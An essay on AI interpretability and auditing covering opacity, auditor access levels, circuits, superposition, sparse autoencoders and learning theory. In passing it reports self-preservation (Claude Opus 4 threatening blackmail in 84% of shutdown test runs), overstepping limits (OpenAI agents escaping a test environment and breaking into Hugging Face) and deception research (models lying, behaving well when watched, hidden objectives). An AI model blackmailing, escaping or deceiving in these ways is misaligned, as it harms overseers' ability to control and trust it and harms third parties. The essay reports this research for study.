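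Gradients can still help with explanation. The slope of an output with respect to each activation suggests which activations matter most to an answer. A researcher might look at those first, but then has to find out what they represent.

### Secrecy, training and scale

Sociological critics begin by asking who can't see into a system, and why. In a 2016 article in *Big Data & Society*, summarised by the website DataEthics, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people can't read code. The third comes from machine learning itself, whose scale and optimisation methods can make even published code hard for a person to interpret.

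Each kind has a different remedy. A company can end secrecy by publishing what it has hidden, and a reader can overcome illiteracy by learning to program. Neither is enough for the third kind, since a programmer can read all of Karpathy's short, public program and still not know what its trained weights do. Someone who calls all three problems "the black box" may wait for a scientific breakthrough on a problem that a company could fix by releasing a document.

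In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) accuses the industry of encouraging this confusion. Talk of mystery makes the products seem awe-inspiring, which helps sell them, and draws attention away from people the systems harm now. In one of Salvaggio's examples, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 by giving it emails saying that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was having an affair. The model threatened blackmail in 84% of the runs. Salvaggio points out that the testers had written a scenario with only two options, blackmail or accepting shutdown, yet news reports described the black box of superhuman intelligence.

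Companies also make many decisions that have nothing to do with the mathematics of neural networks, such as choosing the training data and writing the system prompt, the instructions that the service adds before the user's text. Elon Musk promised that the chatbot Grok would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI". According to Salvaggio, Grok differed from other chatbots at launch because a line in its system prompt instructed it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Outsiders often don't know what rules a model has been given, which Salvaggio calls "just a policy decision" rather than a black box.

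People inside the companies say that their own researchers don't understand the models either. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses certain words over others. Amodei is not a neutral witness, since he heads Anthropic and writes that the company hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. But he also says that opacity costs the industry business, for example in mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Models with published weights provide better evidence. Outside researchers can study these without anyone's permission, and they still need weeks or months to work out small parts of what the models do.

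Salvaggio accepts that this ignorance is real, but is less convincing in claiming that we know how language models work because they follow statistical patterns in text. That description would fit both a model that threatened blackmail in 84% of runs and one that never did, so it doesn't explain why they differ. The charge about responsibility still holds, because a company that can't explain its model's weights knows what data it used and what instructions it wrote.

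Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, object to the black box metaphor. They argue that it puts the politics of a system inside the machine, which makes access to the inside look like the main political remedy. They call this a category mistake, like that of Gilbert Ryle's visitor, who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks to see the university. Publishing code may give the public nothing it can use. People can also learn to judge and resist a system they have never seen inside, as gig workers did when they developed ways to game surge pricing without access to Uber's algorithm.

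This seems right about harms that show up in a system's outputs. It helps less if a model behaves well whenever anyone is watching, because the public then sees no harmful behavior to judge. How much people can learn from the outside therefore depends on what they want to know, and researchers have measured this for auditors.

### What users, auditors and developers can see

Auditors commonly distinguish three levels of access to a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines them roughly as in the middle rows of this table.

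| Observer | What they can observe |
|---|---|
| User of a chat service | Replies from the finished product, with its filters and hidden instructions in place |
| Auditor with black-box access | Replies to test queries, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or from a version without refusals |
| Auditor with grey-box access | The above, plus some internal values, such as token probabilities or activations |
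| Auditor with white-box access | All weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to train the model further |
| Developer | All of the above, plus training data, internal test results, earlier versions of the model and records of its use |

Someone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access but may know nothing about its training data. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, called access to such surrounding information "outside-the-box". They argued that auditors need the weights to mount stronger attacks on a model, interpret it more thoroughly and test what it does after further training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued for black-box access as the minimum, partly because the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if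 the model can detect that it is being tested, or if the developer tampers with the replies.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much the extra access helps an auditor. They trained small networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model each one could see, how many queries it received and how large it was.

Seeing inside a classifier did little to help an auditor measure its fairness. The auditor estimated the gap between the classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Because that gap depends only on outputs, inside access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor was large enough. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions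 could do no better than chance at catching this, even with many more queries. Seeing the model's raw scores and internal layers helped considerably. Both tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to language models.

The third task was to tell whether a language model was lying. Goyal and colleagues used four models with published weights that had either answered true-or-false questions honestly or followed an instruction to deceive. They scored each auditor by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect auditor would score 1.

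The auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers. With one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing on average. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model and 0.08 for Google's Gemma.

The same auditors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions, and the auditors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the auditors had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. Access to activations gave the auditors a useful signal, but nobody had established what it meant, so nobody could predict where it would stop working. Better methods might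 do more with the same access.

Access to the weights can also help human investigators. Goyal and colleagues describe an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model failed. Amodei describes what appears to be the same exercise and says some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. Since the successful team also had the training data, the game doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed.

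Auditors often get only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers decide whether to grant even that. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without saying what that means. Companies have some reason to be careful, since outsiders can work out details of a model's architecture from token probabilities alone. Evaluators also get little time. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

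The limits became more controversial in 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. By that argument, even examining the final weights would have missed it.

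In September, several AI companies called for evaluators to work inside them. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Another source said that the information companies consider secret can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risks.

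OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the agreements, under which six evaluators will spend four months inside the company with defined limits on what they can see. The evaluators are allowed to explain those limits publicly, which should help readers tell whether a gap in the findings comes from OpenAI's restrictions or from the difficulty of understanding the model.

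## Explaining a model by its features and circuits

Researchers with full access to a network's weights still have to decide what to look for. Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the network by looking for the features it represents and for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out one task. They then change some of the parts to check whether the network works the way they think it does. So far this has worked best on very small networks.

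### A network that adds by going round a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113, where the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and at first memorised them. It got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, so by then it must have been using some general method.

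The network treats each number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It represents a by the point on a circle at that angle, which has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding 113 to a moves the point through exactly k full turns, back to where it started, so the network needs no separate step to wrap round.

The embedding table supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The attention and feed-forward parts then multiply and combine them to get the angle of the sum:

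cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store, so this last step needs only multiplication and addition. The result is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 for every other c.

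With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. If k is 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to almost one full turn. The network avoids this by adding the cosines for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one off by 8 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. The account uses ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The loss halved when they kept only these directions, and rose to 5.27 when they kept only the rest of the activity, which is worse than the 4.73 that random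 guessing would give. They also replaced each of 433 neurons with a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

The explanation also revealed a change during training that could not be seen in the outputs. Accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of passes and then jumped. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did throughout the training run, both with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. They found that the circle method developed gradually from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers.

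This network has more than 200,000 weights, but a page of trigonometry explains nearly everything it does. So a trained network can have an explanation much shorter than its list of weights, at least when the task has a short rule to learn.

### Three features in two dimensions

Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what function their network had to compute, and the network needed only one circuit to compute it. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work. By contrast, nobody has a formula for the next word of a text, and a language model handles a huge variety of tasks with the same weights.

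The addition network also had unusually tidy neurons, most of which dealt with one frequency each. In language models, researchers kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, although researchers now disagree about how common such neurons are. If a neuron responds to both recipes and court rulings, its activation alone doesn't show which one the text contains.

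In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explored a possible reason, which is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. They tested this superposition hypothesis on small networks with invented data, so that they knew the features in advance.

Suppose a network has to store three features in two numbers. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

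A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store the features, the network multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds up the results. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the two stored numbers with that feature's arrow. Any two of the arrows have a dot product of −0.5, so if the strengths are a, b and c,

reading for A = a − 0.5b − 0.5c

The last two terms are interference from the other features. The network then sets any negative reading to zero, using the same kind of fixed function that neurons apply. If every feature is either absent or present with strength 1, there are three cases besides the one where no feature is present.

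| Features present | Stored numbers | Readings for A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it recovers both at half their strength, and when all three are present, it recovers none of them.

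How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 0.7% of cases. The triangle's average squared error, added up over the three features, is then about 0.004. The network could instead give A and B perpendicular arrows and drop C, but its error would be nearly 0.05, even if it always output C's average value. If each feature is present half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for dropping C. The triangle has the lower error whenever each feature is present less than a third of the time.

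The step that removes negatives is essential. Without it, a single feature would produce two false readings of −0.5 whenever it appeared. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network, which lacks this step, never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

Their networks learned arrangements like this through ordinary training. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were common. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger networks have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

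Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to read. In the triangle, the first stored number responds to all three features, so someone who watched only that number couldn't reliably tell which features were present. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks. A feature is also hard to define exactly. They had in mind a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network, and they admit that this is slightly circular.

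### What a sparse autoencoder finds and loses

If a language model does store its features in superposition, researchers have to recover the directions without knowing what they represent. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It takes a list of activations x from one place in the model and computes a much longer list z, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. It then uses z to produce x̂, an approximation of the original list:

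z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

loss = sum over i of (x(i) − x̂(i))² + λ × sum over j of z(j)

The first part of the loss measures how far the copy is from the original. The second part penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes most entries of z to zero. Researchers choose λ to set how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

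The penalty also makes features come out too weak. Suppose x consists of a single feature of strength s, along a direction of length 1. The loss is then (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4. In autoencoders this large, many of the features often never activate. Up to 90% of features were dead in some of the group's experiments, but they reduced this to 7% in the largest one.

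To find out what a feature represents, a researcher reads passages in which it is strongly active. One GPT-4 feature responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. A feature's label can easily be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored highly on an existing test because the test barely penalised labels that also covered text where the feature was inactive. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) says that many of the features were active in no clear pattern, and that mapping all the concepts in such a model might take billions or trillions of features.

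Researchers can measure what an autoencoder misses by replacing x with x̂ inside the model and running the later layers on x̂. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Bushnaq calls this the best reported result (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) and guesses that with most autoencoders, a model performs like one trained with between 1% and 10% of its compute, or less. These losses come from a single autoencoder at a single layer, and tracing a circuit would require several.

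The same GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2% on another common measure, "loss recovered", which compares the rise in the model's loss when the autoencoder is used with the rise when the whole layer is set to zero. In an example from the discussion of Bushnaq's post, a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the autoencoder and to 13 with the layer set to zero. The autoencoder has then recovered 10 of the 11 points lost by zeroing the layer, or 91%. This score is high mainly because zeroing the layer does so much damage. The rise from 2 to 3 is still very large, since it means the model typically gives the correct token little more than a third of the probability it gave before.

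Bushnaq seems right that the compute figure is more informative, although it relies on estimates of how loss falls with training. The figure doesn't mean that the autoencoder has missed 90% of the features. A small share of GPT-4's circuits might be enough to predict the most common tokens, and much of the remaining training presumably improves rarer and harder predictions. So the missing part could include much of what makes GPT-4 better than a weaker model. Even perfect reconstruction would not be enough to explain the model, since anyone can achieve it by listing the model's own activations. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) fine-tunes the language model around the autoencoder to reduce the added loss, but the features then describe a slightly different model. One reply to Bushnaq suggests judging autoencoders by their usefulness on practical tasks, where their results have often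 been weak.

Bushnaq also doubts that a model's features form a single dictionary. Suppose a model represents a thousand animals using fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. A circuit that stores facts about elephants might read the elephant direction, while a circuit that judges whether a pet could trigger allergies might read the furriness direction. The model uses both kinds of feature, but either set alone adds up to the full activations, so one sum can't contain both at their proper strengths. A dictionary of animals would make the allergy circuit appear to have a thousand small connections, and a dictionary of attributes would make the elephant circuit appear to have fifty.

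A commenter objected that the attributes are the real basic units in this example, because the model can't represent an elephant separately from its attributes. Bushnaq replied that describing the model only in attributes would make the elephant circuit very hard to recognise. He suspects that such cases are common in language models and would rather find the circuits first, then infer the features from the directions those circuits read. Nobody in the exchange offers a measured example from a real model, so the elephant example remains a reason for caution.

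### Tracing a single answer

Even a perfect dictionary of features would not show how a model gets from one feature to the next. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to trace these steps for individual prompts, including the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* studies Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a replacement for part of it, using a method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. The replacement has 30 million features in place of the model's neurons, and only a few are active at a time. These features are trained to reproduce what the feed-forward layers compute, so they can represent steps in the calculation, whereas an autoencoder copies activations at one place in a model.

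The replacement doesn't match the original exactly. For each prompt, Lindsey and colleagues add error terms that make up the difference, and they copy the original model's attention patterns. Once these are fixed, the researchers can use multiplication and addition to calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They draw the contributions as a graph, remove the weak ones, and group related features by hand.

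The graph for the Dallas prompt contained both the two-step route through Texas and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. The model apparently computed the state as an intermediate step and also used a stored association between the two cities.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave words that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

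The swap is good evidence that the model has an intermediate step for the state. The evidence for other details of the graph is weaker. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its usual value, a more drastic change than removing it. Some of the agreement between the graph and the tests is also automatic, because the procedure holds features in earlier layers at fixed values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. They warn that a chain of effects in the graph might not exist in the original model. Since they copied the attention patterns, the graph also can't explain why an attention head attended to one word rather than another.

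The method has also produced results that its users didn't expect. Lindsey and colleagues thought the model would improvise a rhyming line until it reached the last word. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing these features there changed the final word, while the same change elsewhere had no effect. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they studied.

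Researchers found that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is rough and depends on their judgement and their choice of prompts. The published cases are all successes, and the researchers say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The cases do show that people can sometimes trace a commercial model's answer through several steps, although the model is far too large for anyone to examine in full.

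### Models built to be readable

If explaining a finished model is this hard, it might be better to build models that don't need a separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued for this in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. Rudin mainly criticized training a second, simpler model to imitate a black box. Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, she reasoned that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. An imitation that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and users may not know when.

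An imitation can also reach the same answers in a different way. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its predictions, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the simple model could have depended on race even if COMPAS used only those two. Rudin proposed calling such models summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

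The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an imitation, so this objection applies to it, and that is why the tests on the original model matter so much. The objection applies less to the addition network, because Nanda and colleagues found the circle method in its own weights.

Rudin proposed instead using models simple enough for their users to read. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicted arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin called the conflict between accuracy and readability a myth, particularly for tables of meaningful variables such as age. Text isn't a table of such variables, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can continue any text well.

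Larger models therefore need other designs. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys several. In one, called a concept bottleneck, the designers choose a list of human concepts, and the model's final prediction can depend only on these. The model loses any useful information that the listed concepts don't capture. Some versions let this information through a side channel, but then part of the model's computation happens outside the named concepts.

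Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections in their models without choosing the concepts in advance. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. With so few connections, a model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

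The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when they froze every other part of the model at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers froze only the circuit instead, performance collapsed.

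One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has only nine connections. One neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

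A second circuit detected whether a list had another list inside it, which affects how many brackets the model needs to close. It averaged a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so two open brackets in 100 tokens gave only a tenth of the average they gave in 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would therefore cause the model to make mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. This supports the explanation more strongly than ablations alone could, because the explanation led the researchers to a mistake they had not known about.

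Gao and colleagues chose these cases because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also did other things. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted. More encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

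Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is much more than the tenfold loss in effective compute from GPT-4's autoencoder, but researchers can study the circuits of the actual model instead of an imitation. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to read. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

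Gao and colleagues have also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They train the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to resemble the signal for single ones, then translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. Using this method to cover everything a leading model does would take far too much computation, so they suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

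## Explaining a model by a general theory of learning

Researchers who look for features and circuits start from a trained network and work backwards. Nanda and colleagues found that their network added numbers by going round a circle, but they hadn't predicted this, and nobody can predict from their finding what the next network will do. Some researchers therefore want a theory of learning from which they could work out in advance which structures training will produce.

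Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is starting to appear. They call it learning mechanics and hope it will be to mechanistic interpretability what physics is to biology. They admit that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error and make little use of theory in their daily work. But the equations of training are known exactly and researchers can measure everything in them, so Simon, Kunin and colleagues see the obstacle as "not *opacity*, but *complexity*".

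Proponents of a general theory of learning want it to make quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check. This matters because a trained network contains so many numbers that a researcher who searches for a pattern after training will usually find one. If the researcher predicts the pattern first, an experiment can show that the prediction is wrong.

### Laws of the training process

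Some networks are simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by both. It has to learn to multiply by some target number s, so its loss is proportional to (s − ab)². If the weights start out small and equal, and training moves them in tiny steps, their product u = ab changes at the rate

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

While u is close to zero, it hardly grows, but then it rises quickly and levels off at s. If u starts at 0.001, it gets halfway to a target of 2 after 1.9 units of time, and halfway to a target of 1 after about 3.5. A network with one such pair of weights for each pattern in its data would therefore learn the strongest pattern first, and its loss would fall in steps. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* notes that many researchers have seen such steps when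 training small networks.

Other laws come from experiment. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w as ½hw², where h is its curvature. With step size η, each training step multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, w overshoots zero by more each time and training diverges. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when every step uses all the training data, the largest curvature of a network's loss tends to rise to about 2/η, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01, and stay near there while the loss continues to fall.

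Simon and colleagues count this among the simple laws that show a theory is coming. Stein and Raidl list the same phenomenon among the surprises that make learning opaque. They can both be right, since the law gives one number for the whole network and doesn't predict where any particular weight will end up. Simon and colleagues also use "opacity" to mean that something is hidden, whereas Stein and Raidl use it to mean that people don't understand how the weights move, which they also attribute to complexity.

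A similar regularity appears in much larger models during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the improvement in reasoning comes from a simple part of the change to each table of weights, a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, this part can be written with 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million. It also moves along a nearly straight path during training, so the researchers could extend the path from early training and reach the final performance in fewer steps.

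This prediction is useful, but it only covers how well a model will perform. Explaining the model also requires knowing what it will represent.

### Beliefs in a triangle

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token. We can therefore ask what a perfect predictor would have to keep track of and look for that in the model. Suppose the text comes from a machine with hidden states. A perfect predictor can keep a probability for each state and update it after every token. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). They predicted that a transformer trained on the machine's output would hold belief states in its residual stream, in an arrangement they could calculate beforehand.

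One of their machines, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. For illustration, suppose that at each step the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then prints the token that matches its state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

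A predictor that has no information about the state starts with a belief of one third in each of the three states. If the first token is A, its beliefs become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next token is B, the predictor first adjusts these beliefs to allow for the possibility that the machine has changed state. It then multiplies each belief by that state's chance of printing B, and divides by the total so that the beliefs add up to 1.

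| State | Belief after A | After a possible move | Chance of printing B | Product | Belief after A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.773 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.850 | 0.097 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.052 |

The predictor now assigns the highest probability to state 2, but it still gives state 1 a fair chance because of the earlier A. A second A would instead have raised the probability of state 1 to 0.975.

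Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with one corner for each state. Seeing an A moves every point towards the first corner, so it turns the whole triangle into a smaller, slightly distorted copy of itself near that corner. B and C do the same at the other corners. A second token puts three smaller copies inside each of those, and so on. After ten tokens there are 59,049 possible sequences, and their points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

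The training data are strings of As, Bs and Cs and contain no triangle. Shai and colleagues recorded a small transformer's residual stream, a list of 64 numbers, at every position on all possible inputs. They used linear regression to find the plane in this 64-dimensional space that best matched the calculated beliefs. The points on that plane closely resembled the predicted fractal, and the match was closer when the loss was lower.

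This very specific prediction was made in advance. But for Mess3, part of the result follows from the model being good at its task. With the numbers above, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state 1), and the same holds for B and C with states 2 and 3. The correct next-token probabilities therefore form a shrunken copy of the fractal, and any accurate model must output them. This makes it less surprising that the fractal also appeared undistorted in the residual stream. It didn't have to, because the residual stream holds the scores from which the model calculates the probabilities, not the probabilities themselves.

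Shai and colleagues also used a process in which two belief states can have the same next-token probabilities and differ only about what comes later. The process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. A predictor that has identified its place in the cycle and just received the first bit gives 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next, whatever that bit was, but it must retain the bit to predict the third. The transformer represented these differences between belief states too, though spread over several layers. Because the differences don't affect the next-token probabilities, finding them is better evidence that the transformer tracks the hidden state.

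Linear regression on activations is a kind of probe, so it shows that the beliefs can be read from the activations but not that the model uses them. A stronger test would move the activations from one point in the triangle to another and check whether the predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires. The theory would be in doubt if they didn't, or if a transformer predicted such a process almost perfectly but no linear projection of its activations matched the beliefs.

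The theory's predictions for English are much harder to work out, because nobody knows what the hidden states are, and there would be far too many for a model to represent in full. If a text had only 20 hidden yes-or-no properties, such as whether the narrator is lying, they could combine in over a million ways. A full belief state would need a probability for every combination, while the residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers at each position. A model would need only 20 numbers if the properties were independent and it tracked each one separately. But properties of real texts are usually related, so a model would have to leave out some of the relationships, and the theory of perfect prediction gives no way to tell which.

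### How much room a solution has

Singular learning theory makes no assumption about where the text comes from. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many different settings of the weights do exactly the same thing. For example, the network with two weights multiplies by 2 whether its weights are 1 and 2 or 4 and ½. The theory can be used to work out which kind of solution a learner should favour when several are possible.

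The learner in question is Bayesian, which means that it spreads probability over all possible weights and shifts it towards those that fit the data. For each region of possible weights, Watanabe's formula gives a quantity called the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss at the best point in the region, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of the solution there. The learner gives each region a probability proportional to exp(−F), so regions with lower free energy are more probable. The first term favours accurate solutions and the second favours simple ones. Since n grows much faster than log n, accuracy outweighs simplicity when there is enough data, but with little data the learner may give more probability to a simpler solution that fits slightly worse.

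*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines the learning coefficient, λ, by the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, a stretch of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the stretch has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is ¼. For ε = 0.0001, the two lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. The second valley has a flatter bottom, so more values of w are nearly as good as the best one. If a model had both kinds of valley, with the same lowest loss, then after 10,000 examples a Bayesian learner would favour the flatter one by a factor of about 10,000^(1/4), or 10.

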